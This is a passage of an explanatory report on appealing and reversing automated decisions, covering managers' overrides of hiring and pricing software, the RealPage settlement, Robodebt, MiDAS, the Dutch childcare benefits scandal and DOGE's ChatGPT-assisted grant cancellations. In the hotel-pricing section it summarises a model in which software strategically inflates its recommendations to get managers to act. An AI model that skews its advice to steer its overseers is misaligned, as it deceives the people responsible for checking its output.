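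The possibility that a driver will appeal won't make a fraud model more cautious unless its owner changes it. The owner will have little reason to do that if reversals cost nothing and the appeals staff never report them to the engineers. In Hübert's model, the possibility of appeal can also lead even unbiased judges to put less effort into getting cases right. A reviewer with 32 seconds per file may well approve a doubtful block more readily if she thinks the driver can always appeal.

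### Choosing the rules of an appeal

The Medicare and Seattle figures don't come from experiments that varied the appeal rules, so they allow only rough comparisons between designs. The formula helps show where an improvement would have the most effect. Each row below changes only one share from the first example.

| Change | Errors corrected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Every wronged person learns of the decision | 150 |
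| Every wronged person who appeals wins | 200 |
| Half of those who know of the decision appeal, instead of a quarter | 240 |

Doubling the number of appeals thus corrects more wrong decisions than making reviewers perfect at recognizing wronged people. In hiring, few applicants know what happened, so giving them better notice would come first.

Representation could raise both the share of people who appeal and the share who win, but the Seattle study can't show by how much. Shavell (2010) suggests making appeals cheaper another way, by letting people choose between a full appeal and a quick screening that leads to a full appeal only if the case looks promising. People who now find an appeal too expensive could try the screening. A platform could settle a case about a changed surname on a driving licence this way in a few minutes. The argument is theoretical, and Shavell says actual appeals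 systems differ from this design.

**Deadlines** for filing an appeal reduce the number of appeals, particularly from people who learn the reasons for a decision late. A 14-day limit would have expired before Ceresa Cohran, the Chicago driver, knew what to contest. Deadlines for the organization's answer help the person appealing, but they need a rule for what happens if the organization misses them. The organization has a reason to hurry if the decision lapses, but it can win by not answering if the decision stands.

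**The burden of proof** affects how often appeals reverse both wrong and right decisions. Suppose that making the organization prove its case raises the success rate of appeals from 60% to 90% for wronged people and from 5% to 20% for other appellants. Appeals then correct 180 errors instead of 120, but they also reverse 90 right decisions instead of 22. That is probably worthwhile for decisions about paperwork but not for decisions about assaults.

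New evidence seems to matter more than a different decision-maker. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse four-fifths of their own denials that they reconsider, and much of this may be because documents were missing the first time. By contrast, two Uber employees reviewed each fraud case in the Amsterdam litigation, but neither heard from the driver. An outside reviewer is more valuable when admitting a mistake would be expensive for the firm, for example because it would owe months of back pay.

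**Putting the decision on hold** during the appeal (suspensive effect) makes each correction worth much more, though it doesn't change the correction rate. It also gives people with bad cases a reason to appeal. A driver who earns as much as Marta and is committing fraud would gain €3,900 from a six-week appeal he is certain to lose, and the appeal would cost him €300. He would gain only about €186 from a two-day appeal.

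## Do managers' overrides improve decisions or make them worse?

Organizations let staff overrule software to correct its mistakes. But staff make mistakes too, and if the software is right more often than they are, their overrides will on average replace better decisions with worse ones. Field studies in hiring and retail give this objection considerable support. However, they also suggest that overrides help in certain kinds of cases, and they were not designed to measure the value of overrides when the software fails badly.

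### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted good performance in earlier workers. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median stay was only 99 days and the firms paid to train them for the first weeks.

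The test helped workplaces keep new workers about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how 445 managers used the results. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over one with a better rating (green was best, then yellow, then red). On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants.

A manager may make an exception because she learned something useful in the interview, or because she simply liked the applicant. The firm can't see which. Hoffman and colleagues describe what a manager gains from a hire as

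*U* = (1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression of talent, and *k* is the weight she gives it, from 0 to 1. If *k* is 0, she makes exceptions only when she has useful private information, so managers who make more exceptions should hire better workers. If managers make many exceptions because *k* is high, they should hire worse ones.

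Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points), her hires stayed 6–7% less time, or about a week less at the median. Managers hired some of the passed-over applicants a month or more later, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare them with the applicants chosen first. Compared with reds chosen ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but this difference was statistically uncertain. In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions produced faster workers, so managers don't seem to have traded length of stay for productivity.

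The study was not an experiment, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. That explanation is less likely because the result held for applicant pools with at least as many greens as vacancies. A bigger limitation is the kind of job, since the workers did one simple task on their own. Managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from bad choices. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's judgement to be worth more when the work is complex.

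### Spare parts, clothes and hotel rooms

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. In the published version, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. They probably did better on growing products because the tool had only a short sales history to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part. The tool has more evidence than any merchant can remember about a mature product, such as a brake pad that has sold steadily for eight years.

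In the 2010 winter sale, managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode its pricing software to pursue an old goal, according to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023). The software recommends clearance prices each week to maximize revenue, and in a 2008 pilot in two countries it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but left the final decision to each country's manager. It expected managers to follow the recommendations because their pay depended on revenue.

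| Countries | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| With franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended keeping. Their old rule of thumb was to mark products down whenever the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and many apparently still followed it. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week needed to sell out made a manager 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation. But selling everything can bring in less money. A shop earns €1,200 if it sells 80 of its 100 shirts at €15, but only €1,000 if it sells all 100 at €10.

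Zara's rules also did not allow a price to rise again during the sale. Overriding a recommendation to wait was therefore harder to reverse than following it, because a manager who waited could still cut the price the following week.

Managers of Zara's own stores overrode more recommendations when they had more prices to set, which suggests that they fell back on the old rule under pressure. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Overwork can therefore lead to careless overrides as well as careless approvals. These figures measure how often managers disagreed with the software, but not what each disagreement cost. The 5.8% compares the software with the old process in two countries, so it doesn't measure how much revenue the other managers lost.

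Hotels have a similar problem with volume. A hotel with ten room types that sells rooms a year ahead has 3,650 prices to keep up to date, and checking each for ten seconds would take about ten hours. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* summarizes research that found hotel managers struggle to adjust prices because they receive so many recommendations. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026) argue that this difficulty also distorts the recommendations, because a manager changes a price only if the gain seems worth the effort, while software that maximizes revenue ignores that effort.

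Suppose a room is priced at €100 and the best price is €104. The manager would ignore a recommendation of €104, so the software might recommend €110 to get her to act. If she accepts it, the price is too high. If she has learned to discount such advice, she may also ignore it on a night when €110 is the best price. In Garcia and colleagues' model, the software biases its recommendations strategically, and managers end up setting worse prices. They also estimate what hotels could gain from full automation, which would spare the manager effort but also remove her power to object.

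All of these studies concern older tools. The Zara data end with the winter sale of 2013, and Garcia and colleagues had circulated their working paper by December 2023. The University of Washington's hiring experiment can't show whether overruling newer AI improves hiring, because the serious applicants in it were equally good. Better AI could change the results in either direction. It makes fewer errors that an override could correct, so the habits of Zara's managers would do more harm. But organizations also give it work that is less standardized than pricing shirts, and in such work a person probably more often has information the AI lacks.

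### When staff know something the software doesn't

Suppose roadworks close the street outside a shop. The software's data show only that sales have fallen, so it recommends lower prices. The manager knows about the roadworks and should keep prices as they are, because lower prices won't bring in customers who can't reach the shop. Staff can also know that the data are wrong, as the child-welfare hotline workers could because they had access to the original records. Or they can know that a case is too unusual for the software's past data to be much of a guide.

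Managers can feel just as sure about an override when they know nothing useful as when they do. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024), which draws on an experiment that gave store managers at a pharmacy chain authority over prices, explains that discretion lets managers use local information in theory, but in practice biases can lead them to worse decisions. Asking managers whether they had a good reason will not distinguish informed overrides from biased ones, since almost all of them will say yes.

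Firms can check whether their managers' overrides improve results. Hoffman and colleagues note that many firms already have the data to repeat their analysis. An experiment would give a clearer answer. A retailer could, for example, let a random half of its managers' price changes take effect and compare profits with and without them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure how managers' interventions affected commercial performance at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers can override them.

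This would be a bad way to test overrides of dismissals, because the firm would have to dismiss some workers whom a supervisor had tried to keep. It could instead follow the workers who stayed because of an override. If they do about as well as their colleagues a year later, the supervisors were probably right to keep them.

### RealPage and the power to refuse a rent

When reviewing prices is tedious, a vendor can offer to accept the recommendations automatically. In August 2024, the US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against RealPage, the largest US provider of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings, partly over how its software handled recommendations. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the main allegation was that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and that landlords who agreed to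 use the software were in effect agreeing to align their prices.

The department also alleged that the software's built-in limits let recommendations go above a ceiling based on competitors' data but not below a similar floor. If the floor was $1,500 and the ceiling $1,900, the software could recommend $1,950 in a strong market but never $1,450 in a weak one. A landlord who wanted to charge $1,450 would have had to override the recommendation.

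RealPage denied wrongdoing. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said the company needed the settlement for "certainty and finality" and to avoid long litigation, according to Multifamily Dive. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that RealPage's lawyers also presented the settlement as an endorsement of changes to its products. Landlords did not have to follow the software's suggestions (Rico, 2025), which counts in the company's favour. But Polish clerks were also free to change a profile, and the extra work involved helped to deter them.

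The settlement terms that the Justice Department (2025) filed in November address this kind of pressure directly. RealPage may not prohibit or discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation, or make rejecting one harder. It also may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own employees for persuading them to accept. It can offer automatic acceptance only if each user sets the limits, including the largest rise or cut in rent. Recommendations must also be able to fall below the floor by as much as they can rise above the ceiling. Other terms restrict the use of competitors' data.

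In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It includes no fine or admission of wrongdoing. It lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four, and a monitor checks compliance for at least the first three.

The settlement protects landlords from pressure by RealPage, but an exception lets property owners and managers record in the software why someone rejected a recommendation. A property company could therefore still pressure its leasing staff to accept recommendations by making them explain every rejection but none of their acceptances.

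Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants who settled deny the allegations. Because these cases ended in settlements, neither court had to decide whether the software raised rents or discouraged landlords from rejecting its recommendations.

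The case also shows that the accuracy objection is incomplete, because whether a decision is "better" depends on whose interests count. If the software did push rents above the competitive level, a leasing agent who refused an increase may have cost her employer money but spared a tenant an unfair rent. A study that measured only the landlord's revenue would count this as a bad override. The hiring and retail studies likewise judged decisions by the firm's interests.

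### Rare failures

We also learn little about rare disasters from average accuracy. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two cases in which software set prices without supervision. In one, it priced a textbook at $23 million. In the other, it priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at these prices would have seen they were wrong. A study of ordinary weeks will probably contain no such failure, so it will record the everyday harm from bad overrides but miss most of the benefit of good ones.

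Let *q* be the yearly chance of a serious failure, *L* the loss it would cause, and *s* the chance that staff with the power to override would stop it in time. If bad overrides cost *d* in a normal year, the power pays for itself when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *d*

Suppose a retailer earns €10 million a year on products that its software prices, and overrides cost it 5.77% of that, as they did at the car-parts retailer. Then *d* is €577,000. If the software makes an €8 million mistake once in ten years, and staff would stop it three times out of four, the power to override saves an average of 0.1 × 0.75 × €8 million = €600,000 a year and is just worth having. If the mistake happens once in 20 years, the saving is only €300,000 a year. A retailer that has never had such a mistake can't know which figure is closer.

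So rare failures do not justify letting everyone override everything. The reply also depends heavily on *s*. Staff will not stop a failure they don't notice, and people who have not overruled the software in years may hesitate to. Simple automatic checks can also catch some disasters without staff. A rule that no price may fall by more than 90% overnight would have blocked most of the one-penny prices. People are most useful against failures that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as the fault that turned some of the hotline's data into zeros.

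But the retailer could let merchants make everyday price changes only on new products, where they seem to do well, and still let any of them stop the software and go back to yesterday's prices in an emergency. Nearly all of the €577,000 comes from merchants replacing one plausible price with another, while protection from disasters mostly requires that emergency power.

For decisions about people, it also matters whether an override cancels an adverse decision or adds one. A firm that keeps a poor worker because a supervisor wrongly cancelled his dismissal can still dismiss him later, but if she wrongly dismisses someone the software would have kept, that worker may lose his home before anyone corrects the mistake. So even if supervisors were less accurate than the software, it could make sense to let them cancel adverse decisions freely but require a second opinion before they add one.

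### Reasons, limits and feedback

Firms that want fewer bad overrides can ask managers for their reasons, limit what they may change, or show them how their choices turned out. Each of these can also discourage good overrides.

**Recorded reasons** for overrides are useful if somebody compares them with the results. A retailer might find that overrides marked "supplier has announced a shortage" usually turn out well, while those marked "price feels too high" usually don't. It could then feed news of shortages into the software and question overrides that give the vaguer reason. If nobody reads the reasons, requiring them only slows managers down when they disagree with the software. Also asking staff to explain a random sample of approvals would show whether they had looked at those cases at all.

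Limits on overrides reduce the damage an overconfident manager can do. Hoffman and colleagues suggest restricting discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, and cite theoretical work in which a cap on the number of exceptions is sometimes a firm's best policy. They warn that limits could demoralize managers and hold back those who have valuable information. Limits can also prevent managers from correcting a serious software failure. A merchant who may change prices by only 10% can't correct a £20 product that the software has priced at a penny, and one who may make only 20 changes a week can't fix thousands of wrong prices. A firm that sets such limits should exempt the power to stop the software.

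Giving managers feedback leaves them free to disagree with the software. Zara first showed managers the revenue figure that its software was trying to maximize, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the software's recommendations. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. Together, the two changes raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%, and helped increase revenue.

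A firm that copies Zara should also show managers the cases in which their overrides did better than the software would have. Otherwise managers may learn to agree with the software even when they have good information. Feedback works best when results come quickly. A shop can learn within a week how well an item sells at a given price, but a recruiter may not know for months whether a new worker will stay.

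## What does it take to undo thousands of wrong decisions at once?

In the earlier example of 10,000 adverse decisions, appeals corrected 120 of the 1,000 that were wrong. If 20 reviewers shared those 120 cases over a year, each would see one every two months and might well take it for an isolated mistake. Correcting the other 880 requires re-examining the rule and reopening every decision made under it.

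Governments have several times had to undo thousands of wrong decisions at once, with very different results. England replaced its 2020 exam grades in four days. Australia expects to keep compensating people until 2028 for debts it began raising in 2015.

### Four days for the grades, longer for the places

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's A-level grades, which universities use for admission, and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then standardized the grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on the rankings and on each school's past results. When pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade no matter how well she would have done in the exam.

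Ofqual first tried to deal with the complaints through appeals. On 15 August it published rules for appeals based on mock exams, and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August it replaced the algorithm's grade with the teacher's estimate wherever the estimate was higher. Pupils didn't have to apply, because the exam boards already held both grades for every pupil and only had to choose the higher one.

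Universities had already filled places based on the old grades. The admissions service, UCAS, estimated that about 15,000 pupils rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but medical schools still had a limited number of hospital placements, and some students had to wait a year.

The new grades were also inaccurate. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28% under the algorithm to about 38%, far above previous years. Ofqual had no exam results to check against, so it could not tell which pupils deserved the higher grade and gave it to all of them. That was probably the best choice available in August, but it made competition for places harder the next year.

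### How averaging created debts in Australia

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, so the software divided each total evenly across the fortnights.

A hypothetical student earns nothing from July to December and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In January he starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the Australian tax year in June, he has earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

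| July to December | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

He received A$6,500, the correct amount, but the software calculates that he owes A$5,850. Averaging would have given the right answer if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into Robodebt, points out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't have stable earnings, particularly students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

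The averaged figure might have been harmless if it had only been a reason to look more closely. But Justice Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the scheme required the person to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who didn't owed the debt. The government then deducted it from later benefits, took tax refunds or recovered money from bank accounts.

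This moved the burden of proof to the person with the weaker records. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an Australian financial regulator's overview of the inquiry. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed payslips from a café job five years earlier. The debt stood if the café had closed, if the letter went to an old address, or if the person ignored it because he knew he owed nothing.

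### Why losing in the tribunal did not stop the scheme

Some people appealed and won. The minister Bill Shorten later told parliament that, from 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging income (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the department went on averaging other people's income.

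The department could have challenged these decisions at the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the case and its findings public. The Canberra Times reports that the department did not appeal the 2017 decisions by tribunal member Terry Carney or similar ones that followed. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and that its silence shielded the government from bad publicity. As a result, other recipients and the lawyers who might have helped them could not easily learn that the argument had worked.

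Whatever the officials' motives, the government had a financial incentive to do this. The average debt was about A$4,000, so giving up one case cost very little, while a public defeat put the whole A$1.76 billion at risk. An organization that can quietly pay off each successful appellant may keep a bad rule for years, even if its appeals process decides every case correctly.

The government had other warnings. Its own lawyers had expressed concern about averaging in late 2014, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The inquiry concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. The scheme ended almost three years later, in the same month that a class action began.

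### Refunds first, compensation later

The scheme had unlawfully asserted debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach. In 2020 the government started to repay the money, mostly without asking people to claim it. It could calculate the refunds from its own accounts, which showed whom it had charged and how much each person had paid.

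Refunds did not compensate people for what happened to them before they got their money back. A settlement approved in 2021 added about A$112 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the agency distributed this money in 2022. If all 381,000 people who had paid shared in it, their payments averaged less than A$300.

The public inquiry, a royal commission, then published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not handed over in the class action. The documents supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, as InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reported. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement totals A$548.5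 million. Beach approved it in June 2026.

The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to be mostly money the government never had a right to. The A$1.76 billion in debts, the A$112 million and the A$548.5 million add up to A$2.42 billion, and only A$587 million of that total is compensation, before the litigation funder takes its share.

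The new compensation also isn't automatic. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people to register by 6 March 2026 or receive nothing. One objector argued that many victims were unlikely to realize this, because they had not had to register for the first settlement. The court accepted registrations until 15 May, and about 125,000 people registered. Even if all of them had unlawful debts, they would be only 29% of the people the scheme charged.

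Those who paid a debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, unless they actually owed at least as much as they paid. People who did owe that much, and those who never paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can also claim, because some deaths connected with the debts have been documented. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the assessed ones by July 2028, so victims may have to wait longer for a sum that reflects the damage.

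### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt sent people a request for an explanation before it charged them, but in October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed fraud. MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

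The 93% applies only to the findings that no human had reviewed, not to all 50,000 cases, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false. If these all came from the unreviewed group, that group contained about 20,000 / 0.93 = 21,500 findings. Some of the reviewed findings may also have been false. The plaintiffs' lawyer, David Blanchard, expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals, which would include about half of the reviewed findings. He was not neutral, but his estimate is a reason not to blame all the errors on the lack of human review.

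Few of the accused could have corrected this by appealing. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time. MiDAS also reviewed claims from the previous six years, some dating from 2007. Open Minds adds that appeals upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, which it presents as a 92% error rate. Appeal results are normally a poor guide to the error rate, but here the state's own review gave almost the same figure.

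The agency added large fines to the supposed debts and seized wages and other assets. The 2017 settlement provided for reversing false findings and issuing refunds. Victims needed a separate lawsuit to get compensation. It began in 2015, and the state fought it as far as the Michigan Supreme Court. After losing there in 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that final approval took another 15 months. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) noted that the victims had by then waited nearly nine years.

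Most of the people accused got no share. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused and about 8,100 were on the list of eligible claimants. Only those who lost money on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, because state law gave people six months to bring a claim and the lawsuit began that September. A worker whose wages the agency took in January 2015 could get them back but received nothing for a missed rent payment or a ruined credit record. The 8,100 would have received an average of about $2,500 before legal fees.

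### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. But the rule that staff applied afterwards was the main reason families were ruined.

Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could prove only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The unproven €200 was one sixtieth of the total cost, so a proportionate correction would have reduced her benefit by one sixtieth, or about €167. The tax authority instead held that a parent who could not prove the full payment had no right to any benefit for that year, so it would have demanded all €10,000 back. It also refused payment plans to many parents who it believed had acted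 intentionally or with gross negligence.

Dutch parents could not rely on appeals either, though for the opposite reason to the Australians. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. So parents who appealed mostly lost, which made the rule seem right. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

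By then it had promised €30,000 to every wronged parent, whatever the size of the original demand. The payment was meant to help people quickly, but the tax authority still had to decide who had been wronged. It had no reliable list, because its files were incomplete and the harm came from several practices over many years, so it asked parents to come forward. Nearly 70,000 did, far more than it had planned for, and it recognized only about six in ten as victims. It had to check every application, so families with obvious cases waited behind thousands of doubtful ones.

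Many parents had also lost much more than €30,000. Some had lost a home or a business, or borrowed from relatives to pay the tax authority. The government took over certain private debts, created payments for the children and set up procedures for additional losses, each with its own assessments and objections. In 2020 it had set aside about half a billion euros, but within a few years its cost estimates passed €5 billion. Much of the work on additional losses was still unfinished in 2025.

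Promising less money might have made compensation faster. The tax authority could have immediately repaid the demands it had records of, added a modest fixed sum, and kept detailed assessments for large losses. But in late 2020, a modest sum would have seemed insulting to people who had waited years for anyone to believe them.

### Grants and contracts that language models marked for cancellation

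In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created to cut spending, did most of the work. Judge McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how they chose the grants.

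NEH staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, pasted short descriptions of the grants that staff had considered unrelated into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or supply the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a plan to digitize old books with movable flaps.

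By law the decision belonged to NEH, but its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, could not see how the cancellation list was made or change it. He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. When he asked DOGE to spare grants where the stated reason showed no link to DEI, DOGE refused, then sent the cancellation letters with his name typed at the bottom.

Better answers from ChatGPT might not have saved many grants. DOGE spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, and it cancelled some without marking them as DEI. This helped the court undo all the cancellations together. The government argued that someone would have to check whether each grant was labelled correctly, but McMahon held that the process used for all of them was illegal. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government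 to withdraw every cancellation notice and inform all the recipients.

An order from July 2025 had barred NEH from spending the grant money on anything else while the case continued. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, described the funds as "essentially 'escrowed'". Without that order, the recipients might have won this ruling after the money for their grants was gone.

The records mattered just as much. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. DOGE had kept a fairly complete account of its method, but the government handed it over only after the court ordered a proper search. That search produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets with the chatbot's answers.

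McMahon did not order immediate payment. According to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), each recipient must submit a form showing that the project can still go ahead. NEH may close any award whose recipient did not respond by 30 November 2026, and warned that processing could take several months. A project that had four months left when DOGE cancelled its grant gets seven months from reinstatement, three of them for restarting. Recipients can claim many of the costs they incurred while their grants were cancelled, but NEH offers no extra money for the disruption.

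For some recipients, reinstating a grant falls well short of restoring what they lost. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor with a $60,000 grant for a book, says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university, and she would probably have to arrange another leave. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at a historical society that depended on NEH money, and a reinstated grant does not by itself bring the fellowship back.

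At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), most of the contracts under threat survived without a court case. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer, built an AI tool that flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. ProPublica found that the tool had misread the value of about 1,100 contracts as $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000. Lavingia said he knew others would check the list.

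The department's inspector general later reviewed 2,210 contract actions that officials had considered for cancellation. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reports that the department had ended 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never ended the other 1,775. Nothing shows that the 2,210 actions match the contracts the AI flagged, or that the 435 cancellations were wrong, so we can't conclude that people caught 80% of the AI's mistakes. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, says the department generally followed the rules for ending contracts. But some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, and if that meant five hours for 300 reviews, they had one minute for each.

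The department also had trouble saying what it had cancelled, which would make the cancellations hard to reverse. Two senators called the list of cancelled contracts it sent them "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica. It initially reported ending contracts worth $120.9 billion, about 110 times the inspector general's figure (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

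### What decides the speed and the cost

| Case | Time until the decisions were withdrawn or the practice ended | What people had to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | 4 days | Nothing for the grade; contact a university about the place |
| MiDAS | Almost 2 years | Qualify under a cut-off date for compensation |
| Robodebt | Over 4 years | Nothing for most refunds; register for the later compensation |
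| Dutch childcare benefits | Many years | Apply, and prove additional losses |
| NEH grants | 13 months | Submit a form and restart the project |

A list of the people affected saves more time than anything else an organization can prepare in advance. Ofqual and the Australian government could correct records without waiting for anyone to come forward. The Dutch tax authority had to find its victims by advertising a payment, which also attracted people it had not wronged. A technical rollback would not have produced such a list in any of these cases.

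Even with a good list, an organization has to choose between reversing every decision and examining each one. Let *p* be the share of the decisions that were right, *b* the cost of reversing one of those by mistake, *r* the cost of examining a case, and *w* the harm that waiting does to a wronged person. Reversing everything is better if

*p* × *b* < *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

In Michigan, 7% of the unreviewed findings were right. If the average demand was $3,000, cancelling them all would have given up an average of 0.07 × $3,000 = $210 per case. A proper review could easily cost that much in staff time, even without counting any harm from the delay, so the state had little reason to examine each file before cancelling.

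The Dutch payment was different because about 40% of the applicants did not qualify. Paying everyone would have wasted 0.4 × €30,000 = €12,000 per applicant. If a check cost €2,000, skipping the checks would have made sense only if waiting did more than about €16,700 of harm to each wronged family. The harm was surely that large for some families, but the government could not know which ones without checking.

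The same organization can therefore use both methods. It can cancel debts and repay money automatically, because the amounts are in its own accounts and wrongly reversed cases cost little. It can then examine claims for illness, lost homes or lost careers individually, because a flat payment would be too small for some people and far too large for others. Australia has ended up with something close to this after two settlements.

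None of this can start until the organization accepts that the rule is wrong, and in Australia that took longer than paying most of the refunds. Officials had reasons to hesitate, because admitting an error exposes the organization to claims, and most of the decisions may turn out to have been right. But the organization can stop collecting money while it finds out. If Australia had suspended Robodebt at the start of 2017, people would have kept the money the government took from them over the next 34 months, and the government could still have collected any debts that proved to be real.

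## How can actions taken by AI agents be rolled back?

In the grant cancellations, ChatGPT only labelled the projects, and people sent the letters. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, could have sent the letters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains why an agent's mistakes are harder to recover from than a chatbot's. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's mistake may already have changed a price, an order or an account by the time anyone notices, and the agent may have taken further steps that depend on it. An organization that wants to be able to override an agent has to build in a way to do so before the agent acts, or else prepare to undo the action afterwards.

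### Shops and cafés run by AI

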